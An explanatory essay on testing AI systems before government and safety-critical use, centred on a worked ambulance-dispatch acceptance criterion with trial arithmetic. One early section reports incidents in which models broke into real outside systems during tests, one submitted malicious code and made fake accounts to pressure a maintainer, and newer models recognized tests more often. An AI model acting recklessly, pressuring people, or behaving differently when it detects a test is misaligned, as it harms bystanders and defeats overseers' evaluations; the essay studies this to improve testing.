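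Pressure to connect them is strong. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, and did not complain that the models were old, so a 30-day rule for new models would do little for this official. Adding the features would help, but earlier tests of the chatbot would then be a poor guide to the new system.

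### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a gun, a language model can detect clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a task that looks like a puzzle, and behave differently as a result. Two sets of incidents from 2026 show how this complicates the evidence from testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Tests may therefore exaggerate the danger, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid in real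 use. But a military agent could also mistake a real network for a simulation, as these models did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. During a test, one of Anthropic's models submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so the system was not quite the same as the one ordinary users would have had.

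The institute then replayed the scenario, as it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, which counts against the explanation that it attacked only because it believed no real person was involved. When testers asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so testers can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do as an agent.

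Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output mentioned more often that they were in a test. They may have become safer, or better at spotting tests, or both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it recognizes a test and 10 percent when it does not. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers will see misbehavior in 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.8 percent of runs. If the next version recognizes 95 percent, they will see it in about 1.5 percent. The measured rate has almost halved, but the rate in real use is still 10 percent.

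Testers can compare runs in which the model's output mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They can also build scenarios from records of real work, which contain fewer artificial clues. Neither method is complete, so some of the evidence has to come from monitoring after fielding. That makes it more worrying that three of the ten organizations GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would do this monitoring. The Pentagon is replacing Anthropic's models with other companies' models, and its testers would need to make the same comparisons for each new model.

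### Waivers and the risks of old models

Khlaaf argues that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems because it checks whether suppliers' claims are true. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes the broader complaint that Trump's memorandum gives only "lip service" to rights and privacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

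Critics can also object to the incentives in Hegseth's strategy. The AI office must report speed every month, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Usage is easy to count, but a model can be popular even if it gives fluent wrong answers. When Michael defended the change of suppliers, the evidence was that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, which doesn't show that the models are more accurate. Measuring the effect on missions could correct this if the measure includes mistakes, but Hegseth did not specify whether it should.

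Supporters can reply that a waiver doesn't have to remove any useful test. The board might let the Navy accept a security authorization that the Army has already granted, saving weeks of repeated paperwork. Hegseth asked for this kind of sharing. The portal's long wait for ChatGPT also shows that a slow process isn't necessarily thorough, since users can wait months for a security review that never checks whether the model's answers are right.

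Old models also have risks. Attackers have had longer to find ways to trick them, and staff who have better tools at home may be tempted to use them for official work. A department should have to show that a new version is good enough before installing it, but it should also have to show that the old version is safer if it delays the update.

This reply is convincing for narrow waivers, but nothing in Hegseth's memo keeps them narrow. Trump's June memorandum offers a better approach. Agencies may make exceptions to its rule on ending certain AI contracts, but each exception can last no more than a year, and the agency's head must personally report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could follow the same practice and also record which use each waiver covers, so that a waiver letting clerks try a new model would not allow anyone to use it for choosing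 targets.

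## Writing an acceptance criterion for an AI system

The Pentagon's rules require officials to test AI systems but leave those officials to set the pass mark. An invented example shows what that involves. A regional ambulance service answers 100,000 emergency calls a year. About 10,000 are urgent, meaning the patient could die or suffer lasting harm unless an ambulance leaves within minutes. A supplier offers a model that monitors each call and puts a flag on the dispatcher's screen if the call seems urgent. The dispatcher still decides what to send.

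### What counts as a failure

Officials want to limit deaths and injuries caused by ambulances leaving too late. Counting deaths would take too long, so they need a measure that testers can observe sooner. In each trial, an actor re-enacts a recording of a real urgent call, and an ordinary dispatcher handles it with the model running. The trial is a failure if the dispatcher has not sent an ambulance within two minutes, for whatever reason. If the software crashes halfway through, testers must count the result rather than restart the trial, because a real caller could not start the call again.

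A model that flagged every call could do well on this measure, so the criterion also needs a limit on false alarms, such as flagging no more than 5 percent of routine calls. Testers can check this easily by playing recordings of routine calls to the model. If it flags 80 of 2,000 (4 percent), they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 4.7 percent, so the model passes.

The conditions of use might be English-language calls from this region, handled by dispatchers with the standard training. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats such conditions as a probability distribution from which testers can draw cases at random. Last year's calls could supply that distribution. If 8 percent of urgent callers had a bad phone connection, about 8 percent of the trials should include one.

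Officials must then decide how many failures are acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found that no major AI framework in Europe, China or the United States specifies an acceptable failure rate. It proposes that a public authority choose the rate, because that is a value judgment, and that technical staff then check whether the system meets it. In this example, dispatchers working without the model fail on 3 percent of urgent calls, or 300 a year. Officials decide that the new system must fail on less than 1 percent.

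### The arithmetic of a clean test

The simplest test requires a run of trials with no failures. If the system's true failure rate is p, it succeeds in one trial with probability 1 − p and in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Officials who want confidence C, such as 95 percent, need that probability to be no more than 1 − C for a system that fails at the limit:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

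n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, n is at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. For a limit of 0.1 percent they need 2,995.

As a rough rule, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives exact limits of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. A robot that succeeds 20 times in a row could still fail about one time in seven.

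This method cannot show that a failure is very rare. Levy and Perl cite an aviation standard under which a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing alone would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show this. Aviation standards also set rules for how engineers develop the software.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a language model. Kaur, who works at a security firm, also arrived at 299 prompts for a harm that occurs 1 percent of the time. Public test sets are large enough for harms that common, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

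### Accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one

The 299-trial test protects patients from bad systems, but it can also reject good ones. A system that fails on 0.5 percent of urgent calls, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing (0.995^299).

Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In this example, patients bear both risks. If the agency wrongly rejected the 0.5 percent system, dispatchers would fail on 300 urgent calls a year instead of 50.

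Allowing some failures reduces the producer's risk, but testers need more trials to keep the consumer's risk at 5 percent:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 4 | 913 | 5% | 52% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 5% | 82% | over 99% |

A 95 percent confidence level does not mean that 95 percent of the systems that pass are good. If half of the systems suppliers submit fail 1 percent of the time and half fail 0.5 percent of the time, about 18 percent of those that pass the 299-trial test will have the higher failure rate. With 1,940 trials, that share falls to about 6 percent because many more of the systems with the lower failure rate pass.

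Defense testers have known about these trade-offs for decades. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) gives an example in which testers have 50 trials to show with 80 percent confidence that a weapon is at least 81 percent reliable. The weapon has to be 88.5 percent reliable to have a 79 percent chance of passing. The panel recommended choosing a test's size by comparing the cost of more trials with the harm those trials would prevent by reducing wrong decisions. It acknowledged that this is difficult when the harm includes soldiers' deaths, but thought officials should make those judgments explicit.

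The National Research Council also found a widespread belief among defense testers that statisticians would always recommend tests nobody could afford. Tests that destroy missiles may be that expensive, but simulated phone calls are cheap. If each call takes ten minutes, 1,940 calls take 323 hours, or about eight working weeks for one dispatcher and one actor. This test takes about 270 more hours than the 299-trial one, but it raises the chance of passing by 60 percentage points for a good system with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent. That prevents an expected 0.60 × 250 = 150 failures in the first year, which justifies the extra work.

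### When 300 trials count as 55

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. To save effort, testers might write 30 scenarios, such as a child choking or a man with chest pain, and run each ten times with different actors. The resulting 300 trials would not be independent, because a model that gets one choking call wrong will probably get the next one wrong too.

The correlation within scenarios measures how alike their results are. It is 0 if one result is no guide to another and 1 if all ten always come out the same. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the design effect, which for groups of equal size is roughly:

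1 + correlation × (trials per scenario − 1)

With a correlation of 0.5 and ten trials per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 300 trials therefore provide about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 / 5.5). If none fails, testers can rule out only failure rates above roughly 5 percent, compared with 1 percent if all 300 trials were independent. The same correction reduced the effective sample size of the Sergeant York's 1,200 chances to fire.

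Running each scenario more often hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited repeats of one scenario are equivalent to at most 1 / 0.5 = 2 independent trials, so the 30 scenarios are equivalent to at most 60.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic when testers repeat exactly the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from about 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents run up to 64 times on each question in two test sets. On the hardest questions, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for the more capable GPT-5, so repeats may be even less informative for more consistent models. In the paper's example of a 400-run budget, running 100 tasks four times each gave a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

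Some testers have a language model score each result several times to guard against errors. This helps little, because the model mostly repeats its first mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one test set, ten ratings of the same item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Repeats are more useful if officials care only about those 30 scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An ambulance service needs to measure the second, so the best plan is to base every trial on a different recorded call.

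Even then, trials with the same dispatcher will be somewhat alike. The National Research Council suggested small preliminary tests to measure variation within and between scenarios. If such a test found a design effect of 1.2, testers would need about 2,330 calls instead of 1,940.

### What more trials cannot fix

A random sample of last year's calls cannot include anything that first happens next year, such as an epidemic with unfamiliar symptoms. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, states that deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data.

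Sampling can also miss conditions that already exist but are rare. If callers with a particular speech disorder make 0.2 percent of urgent calls, a random sample of 299 has a 55 percent chance of including none. The model could fail every one of these callers, 20 people a year, and still pass. Testers can test known groups separately. If the model handled 59 trials with one group without a failure, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate for that group is below 5 percent.

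Testers can estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure, even one that nobody has thought of. If 20 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 trials, that chance is roughly 20 / 1,000, or 2 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this method that lets testers check the estimate after every trial and stop as soon as it is low enough. When the method was tried on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent.

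The method assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, or differ from them in a known way. It also treats all failures alike, so a misspelled street counts as much as an ambulance sent to the wrong city. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an extremely rare failure could be arbitrarily severe.

Adversaries raise a different problem because they choose the model's inputs. Callers might learn that saying "not breathing" brings an ambulance sooner and start saying it about a sprained ankle. Past recordings contain few such calls, so testing on more recordings would not solve the problem.

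A skilled team that tries to trick the system can provide better evidence. In an illustration by Kaur, the team succeeds against an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and against a safe one 10 percent of the time. One failed attempt divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50 to 10 percent. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 prompts if the harm occurred once in 1,000. However, Kaur made up the two success rates, and a real team would have to estimate its own by attacking systems already known to be safe or unsafe. A team that can break any system provides no such evidence.

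Users also change how they work with a system over time. Suppose a model flags 95 percent of urgent calls, and dispatchers act on every flag. During the test, dispatchers also catch 90 percent of the urgent calls that the model misses, so 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent of urgent calls are missed overall. After a year of relying on the flags, they catch only 60 percent of the calls that the model misses. The overall share missed rises to 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 percent, although the software has not changed. A second test after a year could detect this increase, which a larger test in the first week would have missed.

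### Comparing the model with the dispatchers

An older system can serve as a control. When the Army tested the Longbow Apache helicopter, it also tested the older Apache. According to the National Research Council, planners wanted to detect an improvement of ten percentage points in the chance of hitting a target, with each of the two risks at 10 percent. That required about 325 chances to fire for each helicopter. Those chances were grouped within simulated battles, so they were probably equivalent to fewer independent trials.

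By the same formula, the ambulance service would need about 600 urgent calls with the model and 600 without it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 3 to 1 percent. This comparison protects against an unusually easy test, since easy calls would lower the failure rate in both groups. It is less reliable if dispatchers improve during the test, so half of them should start with the model and half without it.

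A trial in Copenhagen shows why the comparison matters. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analyzed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. Over 16 months, the model recognized 85.0 percent of arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent. A buyer who saw only those figures would expect the alerts to save lives.

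For each call in which the model suspected a cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly chose whether to show dispatchers the alert or hide it. Dispatchers recognized 93.1 percent of the confirmed arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. They were no faster with the alert. The researchers concluded that dispatchers often did not comply with the alerts. Dispatchers had some reason to be skeptical. Cardiac arrests made up only 0.7 percent of calls, so more than four in five alerts were false.

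The trial did not prove that the alerts were useless. It was designed to detect a ten-point improvement, and with 654 confirmed arrests, the results were consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 2.7 percent more ambulances, a trade that a health service might well accept.

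The model was also offline for a quarter of all calls. If arrests were spread evenly across all calls, as the researchers found, the model recognized only about 64 percent of them. That is a lower share than the dispatchers recognized, which is why a criterion should count downtime.

Current practice also matters when setting the threshold. A system that fails on 1.5 percent of urgent calls would halve the current failure rate, but it would pass the 299-trial test only 1 percent of the time. It is reasonable to require more than a small improvement, since one software fault could affect every dispatcher at once. But rejecting such a system outright would leave patients with a process that fails twice as often.

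A third verdict reduces this problem. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, allows "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its example, testers require a pass rate of 85 percent, but after 50 trials the plausible range extends down to 79 percent, so they can't yet approve the agent. The ambulance service could similarly give full approval for up to 12 failures in 1,940 trials and allow limited use for 13 to 45. With up to 45 failures, testers could still be 95 percent confident that the system fails on less than 3 percent of calls. They should first confirm that dispatchers without the model fail on 3 percent of the same kind of test call.

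The service must write these rules before the test. A supplier that could keep resubmitting a system with a 1 percent failure rate would have a 46 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in 12 attempts.

### A new version every month

If the supplier updates its model monthly, repeating even the smallest test for each update takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 new trials a year. That number is manageable with simulated calls, but a system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than required, would pass all 12 tests only about 3 percent of the time. The service could accept only four updates a year, which would cut the total to 1,196 trials but delay useful corrections.

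A regression set is a fixed collection of recorded calls that testers replay through each version of the model. Using the same calls for both versions requires fewer calls than using a separate set for each. Suppose the old version flags 1,900 of 2,000 urgent calls. The new version misses 40 of those but flags 35 that the old one missed, for a total of 1,895. Because the versions disagree on only 75 calls, testers can be 95 percent confident that the new version flags at most 0.96 percentage points fewer urgent calls. With a separate set of 2,000 calls for each version, that limit would be about 1.4 points.

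This assumes that the recordings still resemble current calls and that dispatchers respond to the new flags as they did to the old ones. The National Academies recommend evaluating a retrained model under both new and previously observed conditions, so testers should keep adding new calls to the recordings.

Reusing the set also lets the supplier tune its model to the answers. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy that limits what the developer learns from each test and applies a stricter standard to account for the number of versions. For a zero-failure test of 12 versions chosen in advance, dividing the 5 percent risk by 12 raises the number of calls from 299 to 546. A supplier that adapts after each "pass" or "fail" could produce up to 4,095 different versions across all possible sequences of results, which raises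 the number to 1,126. That is still less than a third of 3,588 (12 times 299), provided that the supplier never learns which calls its model failed. Feng and colleagues, who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, consider the standard correction too strict when most updates are improvements, and developed methods that approve more of the good ones.

Testers also have to choose which older version to compare each update with. If they allow each update to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, a system that starts at 0.5 percent could reach 1.7 percent after 12 updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug testing. It occurred regularly in their simulations when approval policies did not control errors over the whole series of updates.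 Comparing every update with the version that passed the full test prevents small losses from adding up, though each comparison is still another chance to approve a bad version by mistake.

Sequential tests usually need fewer trials because testers can stop once the evidence is strong enough. With the same two risks as the 1,940-trial test, a standard sequential test would take about 1,290 trials on average for a system with a 0.5 percent failure rate, and about 740 for one with a 1 percent rate. *Physical AI* describes a sequential method that compared robots with up to 32 percent fewer trials. Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance and keep the system unchanged during the test. The National Research Council noted that such tests can be impractical because it is hard to schedule soldiers and analyze results quickly, but neither is much of an obstacle when the test uses recorded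 calls.

Testers could also count earlier results as partial evidence. Boarnet and Powell (2025), of the US Military Academy, developed a method for testing fewer batches of ammunition when a factory has a good record, and it met the factory's risk limits in simulations. The method assumes that past quality helps predict the quality of the next batch, which is a less safe assumption for a retrained model. If testers counted 299 clean trials of the old version at half weight, they would need only about 150 new ones. If the new version behaved quite differently, the 150 new trials would show only that its failure rate was below about 2 percent.

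### Replaying past calls and limited release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI's researchers replay real past conversations, keeping the beginning of each and having the new model write the next response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, argues that most pre-release evaluations provide little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, partly because models can recognize them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses the replay method in its safety reviews. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. An ambulance service would also need to know how large any increase in errors was.

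The Copenhagen results suggest that replay can predict a model's accuracy but not how its users will respond. The same model recognized 84.1 percent of cardiac arrests in an earlier study of past calls and 85.0 percent live, but replay could not have shown that dispatchers would ignore the alerts.

The service could learn how dispatchers use each version by releasing it at one center first. But if that center handles a tenth of the urgent calls, it gets only about 83 a month. Collecting 299 would take more than three and a half months, and by then the supplier would have replaced the version three times. Limited release works only if updates are less frequent or the first release covers more calls. The results also apply to other centers only if the chosen center is typical, and the people who call that center bear the risk.

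To monitor the system, the ambulance service needs a way to find the urgent calls that everyone missed. It could match its calls to hospital records each quarter, much as researchers in Copenhagen matched calls to a national register of cardiac arrests. Each quarter would include about 2,500 urgent calls. If the service suspended the approval after more than 20 failures in a quarter, it would wrongly suspend a system with a 0.5 percent failure rate about 2 percent of the time. It would catch a system whose rate had risen to 1 percent about 81 percent of the time, and one at 2 percent almost always. NIST considers monitoring after deployment crucial, but its researchers found many unsolved problems with it (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

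### The finished criterion

The tester should be independent of both the supplier and the managers who want the system, and should keep the test calls secret. NIST started a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. With that settled, the ambulance service could write its criterion on a single page:

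| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Harm to limit | Death or injury because an ambulance left too late |
| Conditions of use | English-language calls from this region, with trained dispatchers who make the final decision |
| Measure | Share of urgent calls for which the dispatcher has not sent an ambulance within two minutes, including when the software is down |
| Threshold and confidence | Below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, shown by at most 12 failures in 1,940 trials based on different calls, with more trials if a pilot finds that results are correlated |
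| False alarms | Flags on no more than 5 percent of routine calls, with 95 percent confidence |
| Known rare groups | No failures in 59 trials for each group, or dispatchers handle its calls without the model |
| Tester | An outside office that holds the test calls and publishes the results |
| 13 to 45 failures | Use at a few centers only, with quarterly checks against hospital records |
| More than 45 failures, or too many false alarms | No use; the supplier may resubmit only a changed system, which testers try on new calls |
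| Updates | Each version must pass the regression set against the version that passed the full test |
| End of approval | After 12 months, after more than 20 failures in a quarter if the whole service uses the system, or when someone wants to use it outside the approved conditions |
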